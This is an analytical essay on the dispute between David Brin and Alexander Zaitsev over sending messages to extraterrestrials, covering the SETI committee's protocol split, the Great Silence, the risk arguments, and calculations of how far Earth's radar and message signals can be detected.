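# David Brin's objection to messaging extraterrestrials and Alexander Zaitsev's reply

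## How the dispute over messages to the stars began

Since 1999, a group of astronomers has used a large radar dish in Crimea several times to send messages to nearby stars, in case somebody there is listening. In September 2006, the American astronomer and science fiction novelist David Brin published *Shouting at the Cosmos*, an essay arguing that nobody should do this before a wide and open discussion, because nobody knows why we have detected no signals or who might hear ours. Alexander Zaitsev, the Russian radar astronomer who led the transmissions, answered that the radars used to study planets and asteroids already expose Earth far more than any message does. Brin does not oppose all transmission, and Zaitsev's argument rests mainly on radar beams rather than television signals leaking into space, though popular retellings tend to get both points slightly wrong.

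SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, means listening or looking for signals from other civilizations. METI, messaging to extraterrestrial intelligence, means deliberately sending signals to them. Zaitsev proposed the term METI in 2006, in *The SETI Paradox*. Many people use it interchangeably with "active SETI", but Zaitsev distinguished the two in another 2006 paper, *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*. He described active SETI as a searcher's tactic for getting a reply, and METI as having the larger aim of letting others know that they are not alone.

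Decades of searching have turned up no confirmed signal. Astronomers call the absence of any sign of other civilizations the Great Silence, or the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. It is puzzling because there are many reasons to expect some sign; Zaitsev, for instance, put the number of roughly Sun-like stars in our galaxy at a billion. Brin had been interested in the question since long before the dispute, and had reviewed the proposed explanations in a 1983 paper, "The Great Silence".

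Earth also sends out a lot of radio energy that isn't meant as a message. Some of it is leakage, which escapes from television, mobile phones and other uses not aimed at the sky. Some comes from planetary radar, in which a large dish sends a narrow, powerful beam at a planet or asteroid and astronomers study the echo. The part of the beam that misses the target continues into space. Zaitsev (2008), in *Detection Probability of Terrestrial Radio Signals by a Hostile Super-civilization*, named three dishes then doing this work, at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, at Goldstone in California and near Evpatoria in Crimea. These dishes come up repeatedly in the dispute because they can also transmit messages.

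Engineers compare such transmitters by effective isotropic radiated power (EIRP), the power that a transmitter sending equally in all directions would need to look as bright as the beam does to an observer inside it. A perfect dish of diameter *D*, working at wavelength *λ*, multiplies the transmitter's power along the beam by (π*D*/*λ*)². The Evpatoria dish is 70 metres across, and Zaitsev gave its average power as 150 kilowatts at a wavelength of 6 centimetres. The multiplier is about 13 million, which gives an EIRP of roughly two trillion watts, or somewhat less for a real dish. An observer well outside the beam would see almost none of this brightness.

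### The transmissions from Evpatoria

Zaitsev's messages had a famous predecessor. In 1974 Frank Drake, Carl Sagan and colleagues used the Arecibo dish to send a short digital picture towards M13, a globular cluster (a dense ball of stars) about 25,000 light years away. Zaitsev's messages, sent from Evpatoria, went to individual stars within about 70 light years.

| Message | Date | Targets | Distance in light years | First arrival |
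|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arecibo message | 16 November 1974 | Globular cluster M13 | about 25,000 | in about 25,000 years |
| Cosmic Call 1 | 24 May, 30 June and 1 July 1999 | 16 Cygni A, 15 Sagittae, HD 178428, Gliese 777 | 52 to 71 | 2051 |
| Teen Age Message | 29 August, 3 and 4 September 2001 | HD 197076, 47 Ursae Majoris, 37 Geminorum, HD 126053, HD 76151, HD 193664 | 46 to 69 | 2047 |
| Cosmic Call 2 | 6 July 2003 | Gliese 49, Gliese 208, 55 Cancri, HD 10307, 47 Ursae Majoris | 33 to 46 | 2036 |
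| A Message From Earth | 9 October 2008 | Gliese 581 | 20 | 2029 |

None of them has arrived yet. If someone near Gliese 581 answered at once, the reply would get here in about 2049.

The later messages differed from the Arecibo message in effort as well as distance. The Arecibo message took three minutes and contained 1,679 bits. By Zaitsev's figures, Cosmic Call 1 took 960 minutes to transmit and used about a hundred times the energy. Its 370,967 bits held a sort of encyclopedia about Earth in an invented symbolic language, along with data about the project and the people taking part. The Teen Age Message began with a plain tone, which would let a receiver study how the journey had changed the signal. This was followed by music played on a theremin, an electronic instrument whose nearly pure tones are easy to pick out at a distance, and the message ended with 28 simple images.

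The Arecibo message is a weak precedent for the later ones. Centauri Dreams (2007), a blog about interstellar flight, described it as more of a scientific exercise than an attempt to open a channel. According to Brin, Drake thought active SETI was at best a stunt, and Sagan, whose name is on the Arecibo message, called METI unwise and immature. Even so, objections to METI began almost as early as the practice. Zaitsev recalls that the radio astronomer and Nobel laureate Martin Ryle responded to the 1974 transmission by publicly proposing a ban on any further attempt.

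### The split in the SETI committee

The 2006 dispute began in a small committee of the International Academy of Astronautics, a learned society for space research. In the 1980s the academy brought together the few organizations then engaged in SETI, most of them large government agencies, to agree on what they would do if a search succeeded. They published the agreement in 1989, and it became known as the First Protocol. Michael Michaud, a retired senior American diplomat, led the drafting, and Brin took part. Paul Shuch, who sat on the committee and ran the SETI League, an association of mostly amateur searchers, recounts in *The Politics of Protocols* that the signatories agreed not to respond to a detected signal until "appropriate international consultations" had taken place.

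That undertaking covered only answers to detected signals, and nobody had detected any. A team that transmitted unprompted therefore broke no promise, and Zaitsev's team had done so three times by 2003. A draft Second Protocol would have covered unprompted transmissions as well. Brin describes it as a request that those in charge of radio telescopes not deliberately and significantly raise Earth's visibility until they had discussed their plans in open international forums. Seth Shostak, the SETI Institute astronomer who chaired the committee, summarized it in the International Academy of Astronautics' *IAA Study Group Status Report* of September 2006 as ruling out any transmission "intended for extraterrestrial reception" without international consultation. On Shostak's version, a planetary radar needs no consultation, however bright it is, because its signal isn't meant for extraterrestrials.

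Accounts differ on what happened to the clause. According to Brin, Jill Tarter of the SETI Institute had presented an earlier version to the United Nations about six years before, and the draft was ready to go forward when several members, including Shostak, "abruptly balked". He said they dismissed the idea of prior discussion as paranoid and repressive and hardly allowed a debate. He expected the committee to ratify the change quietly at its meeting in Valencia that October.

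Shostak's report, dated 7 September 2006, gives a different account. The committee had debated the clause for a year. Many members thought it unenforceable and undesirable, since SETI researchers would have to try to talk the rest of the world out of something legal. In a straw vote held over many months, members overwhelmingly preferred to cut the Second Protocol back to match the First, so that it dealt only with replies. The annual meeting at Fukuoka, Japan, endorsed this unanimously in October 2005, a year before Valencia.

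The committee's own papers support Shostak's account of the timing and suggest that the reversal was not abrupt, even if it felt that way to Brin. According to the IAA SETI Permanent Committee's *Minutes* (2004), Allen Tough was already complaining in October 2004 that the draft declaration was too controlling and shut the general public out of making its own transmissions. Michaud replied that it was a guideline with no basis in law. The IAA SETI Permanent Committee's *Meeting Agendas* (2005) list a "transmission protocol change, and straw vote" for Fukuoka.

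"Unanimously" is less impressive than it sounds, though, because few members came to meetings. Nine attended in 2004, and the Fukuoka agenda includes a note about the need for democratic decisions when turnout is so low. In a December 2007 comment on the Centauri Dreams post, Zaitsev counted five of 43 members at that year's meeting. Shostak's report gives no figures for either vote. Brin wrote of a few brief email discussions among fewer than a dozen people, which may well be the losing side's description of the same long debate. Shostak reported that Michaud could not make the agreed changes "for personal reasons" and so handed the job to a small group of other members, but Brin wrote in the same month that Michaud was on the verge of resigning in frustration.

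Brin was at first unsure whether he wanted publicity. He feared that a newspaper scandal might bring back the days when the American senator William Proxmire ridiculed SETI and its budget was in constant danger. But by late September, Centauri Dreams (2006) had told its readers about the draft and asked what they thought. A commenter who was evidently Brin urged them to keep a "fraternal spat" low-key for now.

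The committee met in Valencia on 3 October 2006, and Centauri Dreams later reported that the consultation clause was removed from Michaud's draft at this meeting. If Shostak's report is right, the meeting completed a decision made at Fukuoka. Nine days later, the journal *Nature* published an editorial, *Ambassador for Earth* (2006). The planetary scientist David Grinspoon, who was writing a magazine article on the affair, published Shostak's response. Shostak said that *Nature* had got it wrong and that nobody at Valencia had organized to discourage open debate. He asked, "Who are we to tell the rest of the world how to behave?" and said it was not the committee's place to set rules for everyone.

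The resignations came more slowly than short accounts suggest. Michaud left in September 2007. John Billingham, the former head of NASA's SETI programme and the first chair of the academy's SETI committee, told the Valencia meeting in *A Message from Dr. John Billingham* that he was still working with Michaud on the protocols. He had resigned by the summer of 2008. Brin reported his own withdrawal in a 2013 addendum to *Shouting At the Cosmos*. In his plainest statement of the dissenters' position, he wrote there that their objection "has never been to METI, per se", but to METI without consultation.

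### The exchange between Brin and Zaitsev

In 2005, Zaitsev, with Charles Chafer and Richard Braastad, who had both worked on the Cosmic Calls, suggested that the galaxy might be full of civilizations whose own SETI leaders had frightened them out of transmitting, so someone would have to go first. Brin's essay followed in September 2006. Its central argument about risk is that other civilizations may be silent because they know something we do not. Brin also disputed the claim that Earth is already easy to detect, arguing that television signals and even military radars fade into the background noise within a few light years.

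Zaitsev published two papers in late 2006, just after the essay. *The SETI Paradox* developed the point that if every civilization listens and none transmits, all the searches fail. *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* did appeal to military radars, the missile-warning systems that the United States and Russia had kept running since the 1960s. In it, Zaitsev also wrote that the question of transmitting was beyond the competence of the academy's SETI committee. Brin agreed, contrary to the usual picture of the two camps, but wanted to bring in historians, biologists and philosophers. Zaitsev wanted a separate institute and study group for METI, with the dangers of transmitting as the last of nine questions on its list.

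By September 2007 Zaitsev was basing his argument on planetary radar instead. Centauri Dreams' *SETI's Dilemma* (2007) reports that he argued at a congress in Hyderabad, India, that anyone seriously afraid of powerful aliens should first shut down the asteroid radars. This was a stronger position than the one Brin had attacked, since Brin himself describes a directed beam from a large radio telescope as far brighter than television or military radar. In the comments on the blog's December post, Zaitsev called the two sides "irreconcilable". According to the short 2008 paper, a hostile civilization is a million times more likely to detect the radars than the messages. A Message From Earth went out that October, two years after Valencia.

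The two sides met formally in October 2010, at a debate held by Britain's Royal Society. Shostak, Zaitsev and Stéphane Dumas, another contributor to the Cosmic Calls, defended METI or criticized the dissenters. Michaud and Brin gave papers in reply, as did Billingham and the physicist James Benford, who together discussed how hard it would be for anyone to pick up Earth's television signals. The *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society* did not publish the debate until 2014. Brin's contribution, *The Search For Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, was a long review of the explanations for the Great Silence.

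In *Rationale for METI*, Zaitsev (2011) stopped trying to compromise with the dissenters. He called talk of the danger "idle and pseudoscientific" and argued that a ban on transmitting would be dangerous because it would leave Earth without radar warning of asteroids and make civilization fatally apathetic. Brin restated the case for consultation in 2015 and 2019. Zaitsev retired in 2013 and died on 29 November 2021, aged 76.

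## Does the silence of the sky make transmitting dangerous?

Brin's case for caution starts from the fact that nobody can explain the Great Silence. He never wrote the argument out in steps, but his 2006 essay and the long paper he gave at the Royal Society debate amount to this:

1. Something unknown keeps other civilizations rare, or keeps them quiet.
2. On some of the candidate explanations, attracting attention is dangerous.
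3. Harm across interstellar distances is physically possible.
4. Nobody can recall a message, and it exposes everyone on Earth.
5. Knowledge about planets and life is growing fast, so waiting costs little.
6. Therefore anyone who wants to transmit should consult widely first.

The argument for consulting before transmitting requires only that danger be one possible explanation for the silence. Brin also suggests that silent civilizations know something we don't, which is a stronger claim and the subject of much of the dispute.

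### Sorting the explanations

Brin has catalogued more than a hundred explanations of the silence. He sorts them with the Drake equation, the standard formula for the number of technological civilizations in the galaxy:

*N* = *R* × *P* × *n* × *f*(life) × *f*(intelligence) × *f*(technology) × *L*

Here *R* is the number of suitable stars that form each year, *P* is the fraction of them that have planets, and *n* is the number of habitable planets around each star with planets. The three fractions are the share of habitable planets on which life appears, the share of those on which intelligence develops, and the share of intelligent species that become technological. *L* is the number of years a technological civilization lasts.

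Brin objects to the formula because nobody can observe *N*. Astronomers could observe only how many civilizations show up when they look, which also depends on how far each one has spread and how easy it is to notice. Brin therefore adds three factors: the speed at which a civilization expands, the time each of its colonies survives, and its visibility. *The 'Great Silence'*, an online summary of his 1983 paper, multiplies the number of star systems each civilization occupies by its visibility to us, then adds up the results and divides by the number of stars sampled. The number of occupied systems grows with the cube of the distance the civilization has spread if its colonies last, but with the square if they die off quickly, because only the outermost shell is left.

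The possibility of colonization makes the silence much harder to explain. Brin (1983) argues in *The Great Silence* that if interstellar travel is possible, even at well below the speed of light, spacefaring species or their machines should have spread throughout the galaxy. His later paper cites calculations that self-copying probes could reach every star in about three million years. A good explanation therefore has to cover even the few civilizations that behave differently from the rest. If 99 per cent of civilizations lost themselves in virtual reality, the other 1 per cent could still fill the galaxy.

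In some explanations, the early factors are small because habitable planets are rare, life seldom starts, or it seldom becomes intelligent. In others, civilizations are common but the later factors are small because civilizations die young, stay at home or are hard to see. Brin observes that the first kind of explanation only sounds pessimistic, because if the obstacle lies in our past, we have already got through it and have a mostly empty galaxy ahead of us. SETI's optimists, who expect many civilizations, have to assume that something later stops or hides nearly all of them.

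The equation shows that few of the explanations involve any danger. If nobody is there to hear a message, sending one is harmless. Brin leans towards an explanation of this kind. He suspects that animal intelligence tends to stop just below the level of apes and dolphins, and that humans got past this limit by a rare accident. In a 2014 essay, *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life*, he added another favourite, that most intelligent species get stuck in feudal societies whose rulers suppress curiosity. Such species would pose no threat to us. The 1983 paper ends with a kindly possibility, which Science Frontiers quotes, that the galaxy may be like a nursery in which adults keep their voices down for the child's sake.

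The most dangerous entry in the catalogue is the "deadly probe" scenario, in which one civilization in 10,000 is xenophobic and sends out self-copying machines to destroy any species that discovers radio. This would explain why we hear no exceptions to the silence, since the probes would destroy any species able to break it. Brin later came to doubt one version of the scenario. Earth's atmosphere has shown signs of life for more than a billion years, so a machine that destroyed all life wherever it found it should have been here already. That reasoning doesn't rule out a machine that waits for radio. Step 2 of the argument therefore holds, but it depends on a few scenarios that Brin himself doesn't think are the most likely.

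### How harm could reach Earth

METI's defenders sometimes say that distance makes harm impossible. Brin argues that one physically possible example is enough to refute this, and he gives the example of a simple antimatter rocket that hits a planet at a tenth of the speed of light. He doesn't expect an invasion. He says that none of the leading dissenters has ever raised it as a serious likelihood, and he calls the physicist Stephen Hawking's picture of aliens coming to plunder Earth far-fetched.

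He gives no mass, but a one-tonne projectile would have a kinetic energy of ½ × 1,000 kg × (3 × 10⁷ m/s)², or about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ joules. That is roughly 108 megatons of TNT, about twice the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. It would devastate a region but wouldn't end civilization. A common estimate puts the impact that killed the dinosaurs at 100 million megatons. Energy is proportional to mass, so matching that impact at the same speed would take a projectile of about a million tonnes.

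The attack would also be slow. A projectile launched from Gliese 581 on the day Zaitsev's 2008 message arrives there would take about 200 years to reach us, arriving around 2230. The senders would have to want us dead because of a radio message and be willing to wait two centuries for the result. Still, step 3 requires only that the attack be possible, and none of this rules it out.

The other harms Brin describes would come from an alien probe already in the solar system, which might steer asteroids at Earth or meddle with our computer networks and politics. These scenarios fit his argument against transmitting less well, because a probe that close could presumably detect us without any message. A transmission to another star would matter only if the probe were waiting for orders from home.

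Brin (2013), in *SETI, METI… and Assessing Risk like Adults*, concedes that each bad outcome may be improbable, but says that we don't know the odds even "within many orders of magnitude". He also argues that a danger can be worth guarding against even if it has no known example. In *An appraisal of METI Rationalizations*, he points out that NASA already sterilizes probes bound for other planets and takes still more care with samples coming back, although nobody has ever found a microbe from another world.

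### Would they be kind?

The danger depends largely on what advanced civilizations are like, and both sides argue about that by analogy. Brin cites Jared Diamond's *The Third Chimpanzee* on what usually happened when a technically stronger human society met a weaker one, or when species from separate ecosystems came into contact. The results included slavery, colonial rule and extinction. But the colonizers came in person, carried diseases and wanted land, none of which applies to a radio exchange that takes decades. Universe Today's *First Contact Could Turn Out Well for Humanity* describes a later study that applies game theory and the philosophy of Thomas Hobbes to the question of how bad contact would be.

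The German astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner thought that one part of the analogy did apply to radio. In an interview with Mirjana Gearhart, *von Hoerner on SETI*, he said that contact would certainly end our present culture, which he welcomed because he hoped we would merge into a larger one. He also gave the standard argument for expecting kindness, that badly aggressive species would already have destroyed themselves. Carl Sagan argued much the same, and added that peaceful survivors would have little urge to expand.

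Brin replies to Sagan that rabbits are peaceful and still expand. He has also argued that selfless help is rare in nature outside the family, although he allows that well-fed and educated societies extend it further. For example, people who once ran to a stranded whale for its meat now run to rescue it. The economist Robin Hanson, responding to Brin's 2014 essay, makes what seems the better objection, that a society can become peaceful among equals and still take advantage of those who can't fight back. In the same exchange, the anthropologist Jerome Barkow imagines a species that became intelligent through long competition with a rival species. It might be instinctively hostile to any other intelligence and search the sky for enemies.

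Doubts about alien kindness also weaken the case for listening for beacons. Much of SETI assumes that somebody is transmitting for our benefit with no immediate gain to themselves, an assumption that the book *Extraterrestrial Altruism* (2014) examines.

In 2006 Brin also criticized the origins of the optimists' view. He wrote that Russian radio astronomers favoured METI because of a doctrine "first promulgated" in the 1930s by Trofim Lysenko, the agronomist who dominated Soviet biology under Stalin. According to this doctrine, every advanced civilization must be altruistic and socialist. Brin gave no source, and in his Royal Society paper he dropped Lysenko's name and wrote only of "Soviet dogma". Hanson also says that communist SETI researchers assumed aliens would be communists, so the milder version may well be partly true.

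As a description of Zaitsev's views, though, the charge is polemical. Zaitsev names as forerunners the mathematician Carl Gauss, the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who held that advanced civilizations need to transmit information, which is a different claim from saying that they are kind. Von Hoerner and Sagan reached the same optimism without relying on Lysenko. Zaitsev's own case doesn't depend on extraterrestrials being kind, since he was willing to suppose that powerful and aggressive civilizations exist.

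### Zaitsev's replies

Zaitsev's best-known reply is the SETI paradox. In the 1959 paper that launched the modern search, Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison wrote that if we never search, the chance of success is zero. Zaitsev added that if nobody transmits, the chance is also zero, however hard we search. He included this in the Drake equation as an extra factor, *f*(m), the fraction of technological civilizations that deliberately send messages. To estimate it, he looked at Earth, where a hundred search programmes had run for a total of several years, compared with 37 hours of transmitting. Because the ratio was below one per cent and the public feared METI, he concluded that the factor "tends to zero" here and probably elsewhere.

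The estimate doesn't work because the factor is meant to be a share of civilizations, which can't be derived from a ratio of hours within one civilization. But the paradox doesn't depend on the number. Zaitsev wrote in *Searching for Extraterrestrial Idiots?* that if only an idiot would transmit, then SETI is looking for idiots.

Brin answered that Zaitsev was calling every silent civilization a coward without evidence. He also found it odd to suppose that advanced civilizations were both altruistic and cowardly. If they are so wise and kind and have still chosen silence, he asked, shouldn't we copy them, at least for a while? He granted that Zaitsev might be partly right. Humans descend from sociable, omnivorous apes and may be unusually outgoing, in which case others would be shyer than we are. Brin thought this idea was worth adding to his catalogue, though not near the top. He did not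 think it justified gambling with everyone's descendants.

Brin's question is a strong objection to the belief that extraterrestrials are wise, kind and silent by choice, but Zaitsev consistently believed only that they are silent by choice. A more useful reply to him is that the paradox shows that somebody must transmit, but not that we must. Sagan, Drake and Morrison thought that older civilizations should do the transmitting, which may be safe for them even if it is reckless for a newcomer. Transmitting from Earth also doesn't help Earth's own search unless somebody answers.

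The paradox also covers less than Zaitsev claimed. *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021) applies it only to searches for deliberate beacons. A search might instead find stray radio signals, or the waste heat of a civilization that used all the energy of its star. Cortellesi (2020), in *Reworking the SETI Paradox*, revises the paradox to cover such traces, arguing that SETI is pointless if every civilization chooses to suppress all its detectable traces. Cortellesi still calls it incoherent to favour SETI and oppose METI. This seems too strong, because a listener who leaves the transmitting to others is free-riding but not contradicting themselves.

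Zaitsev's second reply is that civilizations like ours can't hurt us because they can't travel between the stars, and those that can are so far ahead of us that we could never hide from them. He says the advanced civilizations would have noticed the oxygen in Earth's atmosphere, which has been visible for more than 200 million years, and would have watched the planet closely ever since.

Brin accepts the point about oxygen and says its history is even longer. Distant astronomers, he says, may well have Earth on a list of living worlds and may look at it again from time to time. But a planet can have life for a very long time without producing a radio transmitter, so those astronomers may not know that Earth has a technological civilization. Zaitsev's dilemma also leaves out the middle case of a civilization that might be able to launch a projectile but is far from all-seeing. Whether Earth's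 radars have already revealed its civilization is a separate question, which depends on how far away they can be detected.

Zaitsev's third reply is that silence is itself deadly. He credits von Hoerner with the idea that advanced civilizations die of apathy, or "loss of interest", and compares a planet forbidden to send messages to a prisoner in solitary confinement. Von Hoerner did have a similar worry. His *Astronomical Aspects of Interstellar Communication* (1973) suggested that interest in technology may simply pass, or that civilizations may survive their crises only through so much regimentation that they stagnate for good. He doesn't name isolation as the cause in either case. His interview gives Zaitsev some support, because he said in it that a society which weeds out everything dangerous will also weed out curiosity. A permanent ban on messages could be one such precaution, but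 that is far from showing that it would lead to extinction.

Brin replied to another writer who had made a similar argument that a little discussion of a subject as outward-looking as alien life would hardly cause stagnation. This seems right, especially as he wants the listening to continue and does not object to drafting messages. Von Hoerner thought messages were valuable even if nobody received them, because composing them makes us look at ourselves from outside. We could get that benefit without transmitting them.

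### What the silence is evidence for

Zaitsev took the silence as a sign that aliens are timid, while Brin suspected that they know something humans don't. Whether the silence supports either view depends on how likely it would be under each possible explanation. The numbers in this table are illustrative and start from equal probabilities for five explanations.

| Explanation | Probability before searching | Chance of silence if true | Probability after finding silence |
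|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else is there | 20% | 100% | 26% |
| Others hide from a real danger | 20% | 95% | 24% |
| Others are timid, without good reason | 20% | 95% | 24% |
| Others are too far away or not interested | 20% | 95% | 24% |
| Many civilizations nearby transmit openly | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The silence is strong evidence against a crowded, talkative galaxy but barely helps to distinguish between the other four possibilities. It makes real danger slightly more probable, but it raises the probability of groundless timidity by exactly the same amount. Anyone who thinks danger is more likely than timidity after considering the silence must therefore have thought so before. Even the effect on the last row may be too large, since Brin himself compares present searches to looking at the sky through a soda straw. If a talkative galaxy had a 50 per cent chance of going undetected so far,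 the probability of real danger would rise only from 20 to 22 per cent.

The distance row deserves more attention than either man gave it. Von Hoerner guessed that a technological phase lasts 100,000 years, and from this he estimated that the galaxy has 40,000 civilizations, typically 500 light years apart. At that density, there is about a one per cent chance that any of them lies within 70 light years, the range of Zaitsev's target stars. *On the Detectivity of Advanced Galactic Civilizations* (1973) supposes that civilizations more than about a thousand years ahead of us have little interest in talking to us, and puts the nearest one we could reach some 10,000 light years away.

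If other species are silent because they are afraid, that wouldn't prove danger either. In The Space Review's account of the pessimists' worry, a wish to survive and great uncertainty about the risks might be enough to keep most species quiet. In that case they know no more than we do and have reasoned as Brin does, so we can't learn anything from their silence about what is out there. Zaitsev, Chafer and Braastad had proposed such a galaxy in *Making a Case for METI*.

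Hanson comes close to a better version of the argument from silence. A message makes a difference only if somebody is near enough to hear it, so we can set aside the possibilities that the galaxy is empty or that our neighbours are too distant. On the table's numbers, real danger and groundless timidity then each have a probability of about 49 per cent. A 49 per cent chance of danger is more worrying than 24 per cent. But any benefit from transmitting also depends on somebody hearing the message, and we still can't tell from the silence which of the two explanations is right.

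The remaining disagreement is about the stakes. Zaitsev and his co-authors argued that avoiding a risk is also risky, because the first civilization to answer might be a Luke Skywalker who warns us about Darth Vader, or who knows how to avoid nuclear war. Hanson replies that one enemy can destroy us, whereas the most one friend can do is send useful information. This favours caution, unless the information would have saved us from destroying ourselves. Because either result would take at least decades, Hanson sees little to lose by learning more before we transmit.

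In his 2014 paper, Brin expected that we would know vastly more about our corner of the galaxy in another dozen years. Astronomers have since confirmed thousands more planets, which helps with the early factors in the Drake equation. But they have learned nothing about the intentions of anyone who might live there, and finding more planets won't change that. Von Hoerner noticed a similar problem with putting off the search until methods improved. After waiting a thousand years, people could give the same reason for waiting another thousand. Brin avoids this problem only because he asks for a limited delay, of perhaps a decade, and wants people to spend it talking with one another as well as listening for signals.

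## Is Earth already detectable?

One objection to waiting is that it protects nobody if other civilizations already know we are here. Brin calls this the barn-door argument, after the saying about shutting the barn once the horses have left. He answered it in his 2006 essay, before he named it. He wrote that Shostak himself had shown years earlier that Earth is not glaringly visible in radio. He also asked of the people transmitting, if it is too late to stay hidden, "what are they aiming to achieve?"

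Brin later wrote that even the noise of the 1980s, Earth's loudest decade, faded into the background within half a light year, unless somebody pointed a dish the size of Connecticut at us for up to a year. He made an exception for Arecibo and perhaps five other planetary radars. He compared these to a large laser pointer and an airport radar to a match.

That is a big exception, and Zaitsev's case depends on it. Others still defend the broader claim, including Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues (2013), who argue in *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space* that leakage has already revealed Earth's location to any nearby watchers.

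### Zaitsev's million-to-one calculation

In his short 2008 paper, Zaitsev compared all the transmissions made for radar astronomy with all those sent as messages. The roughly 1,400 radar sessions had covered 0.022 steradians, or about 0.2 per cent of the sky. The 16 message sessions had covered about 0.00001 steradians, some 2,000 times less. The radar transmissions had also lasted 500 times as long. Zaitsev multiplied 2,000 by 500 to get his odds of a million to one. People who fear detection would have to ban radar first, and he argued that they can't, because it is indispensable for defence against asteroids. He therefore called all talk of METI's dangers "meaningless".

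Multiplying the two ratios is a mistake because it counts radar's larger number of sessions twice. Radar had nearly 90 times as many sessions as messaging, which increased both the amount of sky it covered and the time it spent transmitting. An observer who watches Earth continuously will catch any beam that ever crosses their star, so the comparison depends on total sky covered, and radar's advantage is about 2,000 to one. For an observer who looks once, at a random moment, the comparison depends on transmitting time, because a transmitter covers only one beam's width of sky at a time. Radar's advantage is then about 500 to one if the beams are equally wide. For an observer who watches part of the time, the advantage falls between these two figures, far below the million to one that multiplying them gives.

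A lead of 500 or 2,000 for radar would still support Zaitsev's argument. The more serious problem is that his figures treat all directions alike, while people aim messages at stars. Billingham and Benford (2011), in *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate*, count about 2,000 roughly Sun-like stars within 100 light years. If radar had lit 0.2 per cent of the sky, it had probably crossed about four of them. Zaitsev's team had by then aimed messages at 14 stars, all within about 70 light years. For a civilization on the far side of the galaxy, sky area is the right basis for comparison, and radar exposes us more. Among nearby stars, however, messages had probably been aimed at more stars than all the radar sessions in history had crossed. A message to a new star usually adds exposure there, because the odds are about 500 to one that no radar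 beam had ever pointed that way.

Zaitsev recognized that radar rarely hits a star, writing in a 2007 paper quoted by Billingham and Benford that the probability of radar "getting into inhabited zones is insignificantly small". But Billingham and Benford underestimate the chance of interception. They put it at one in half a million by multiplying the share of beam positions that contain a nearby star by the share of the year in which Arecibo sends a pure tone. That is roughly the chance at a random moment, and an observer who watched for a long time would have a much better chance.

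### How far the signals carry

Zaitsev leaves signal strength out of his calculation, except for a remark that messages are "practically detectable everywhere in the Milky Way". Engineers test such claims with a link budget, which compares the power arriving at a receiver with the receiver's own noise. Billingham and Benford calculated one for Cosmic Call 1. Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025), in *Earth Detecting Earth*, asked how far away present-day telescopes could detect present-day Earth. Fan, Wright and Lazio (2025), in *Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations That Employ an Earth-level Deep Space Network*, studied the dishes NASA uses to communicate with its distant spacecraft. The results of these studies vary enormously.

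| Signal | Receiver | Range in light years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmic Call 1, readable | 70-metre dish | 3 | Billingham and Benford |
| Cosmic Call 1, readable | SKA-scale array | 19 | Billingham and Benford |
| Cosmic Call 1, energy only | 70-metre dish | 108 | Billingham and Benford |
| Cosmic Call 1, energy only | SKA-scale array | 648 | Billingham and Benford |
| Voyager space probe | SKA | 0.97 | Sheikh and colleagues |
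| Mobile phone networks | SKA | 4 | Sheikh and colleagues |
| Television carrier wave | 1 km² array | 50 | Haqq-Misra and colleagues |
| Deep Space Network, typical | Green Bank Telescope | 23 | Fan and colleagues |
| Deep Space Network, strongest | SKA | 65 | Sheikh and colleagues |
| Arecibo radar, pure tone | SKA | 12,000 | Sheikh and colleagues |
| Arecibo radar, pure tone | 1 km² array | 200,000 | Haqq-Misra and colleagues |
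| Arecibo radar, broadband | 1 km² array | 4.5 | Haqq-Misra and colleagues |

The SKA is the Square Kilometre Array, a very large radio telescope under construction in South Africa and Australia.

Cosmic Call 1 can be detected from farther away than it can be read. The Evpatoria transmitter sent 100 bits a second, shifting its frequency up by 24 kilohertz for a one and down for a zero. To read the message, a receiver has to pick each bit out of the noise in a hundredth of a second. The signal's EIRP of 10¹² watts was too low for anyone at the target stars to do that, even with an SKA. The team also sent a faster version, at 2,000 bits a second, which can be read from less than a quarter as far away. A receiver that adds together four hours of signal, instead of reading each bit, could detect the transmission from about 35 times farther away, but it would show only two spikes in the spectrum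 and not the message.

Billingham and Benford conclude that we have not announced ourselves. Their own figures make this doubtful, because two artificial-looking spikes would be enough to reveal a transmitter, and an SKA-scale array at any of the target stars could detect them if it was pointing the right way at the right time. The conclusion is also in tension with their call for a moratorium, because if the messages are as faint as they say, the case for one has to rest on stronger future transmissions.

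The radar figure is easy to reproduce. The greatest distance *d* at which a receiver can detect a narrow signal is

*d* = √(EIRP / (4π × SNR × SEFD)) × (*τ* / Δ*ν*)^(1/4)

EIRP is 2 × 10¹³ watts for Arecibo. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio needed for a detection, here 5. SEFD, the system equivalent flux density, is the strength of a radio source that would match the receiver's noise. For the SKA it is 1.5 janskys, or 1.5 × 10⁻²⁶ watts per square metre per hertz. The observing time *τ* is 3,600 seconds, and the frequency channel width Δ*ν* is 0.01 hertz. The square root is 4.6 × 10¹⁸ and the last factor is 24.5. Their product is 1.13 × 10²⁰ metres, or about 11,900 light years.

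The same formula gives 0.97 light years for Voyager, but it doesn't give the other two figures from Sheikh and colleagues. They state an EIRP of 965 megawatts for the Deep Space Network, which works out at 83 light years instead of 65. That EIRP looks like a slip for 965 gigawatts, since a 400-kilowatt transmitter on a 70-metre dish should reach nearly a trillion watts. For mobile networks, four gigawatts spread over 20 megahertz gives 0.8 light years instead of four, although they warn that four gigawatts is probably too low. The SETI Institute's *Detecting Earth*, a summary of the study, describes the four-light-year range as enough to reach Proxima Centauri, but that star is 4.2 light years away, slightly beyond even that range.

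Sheikh and colleagues' range for radar is about 18 times Billingham and Benford's best range for Cosmic Call 1, mainly because the signals are different. Arecibo's EIRP was 20 times higher, which multiplies the range by 4.5. The much narrower channel multiplies it by another 7, after allowing for the shorter observing time. Accepting a signal five times the noise, instead of ten, multiplies it by 1.4. But Sheikh and colleagues assume a less sensitive array, which cuts the range by more than half.

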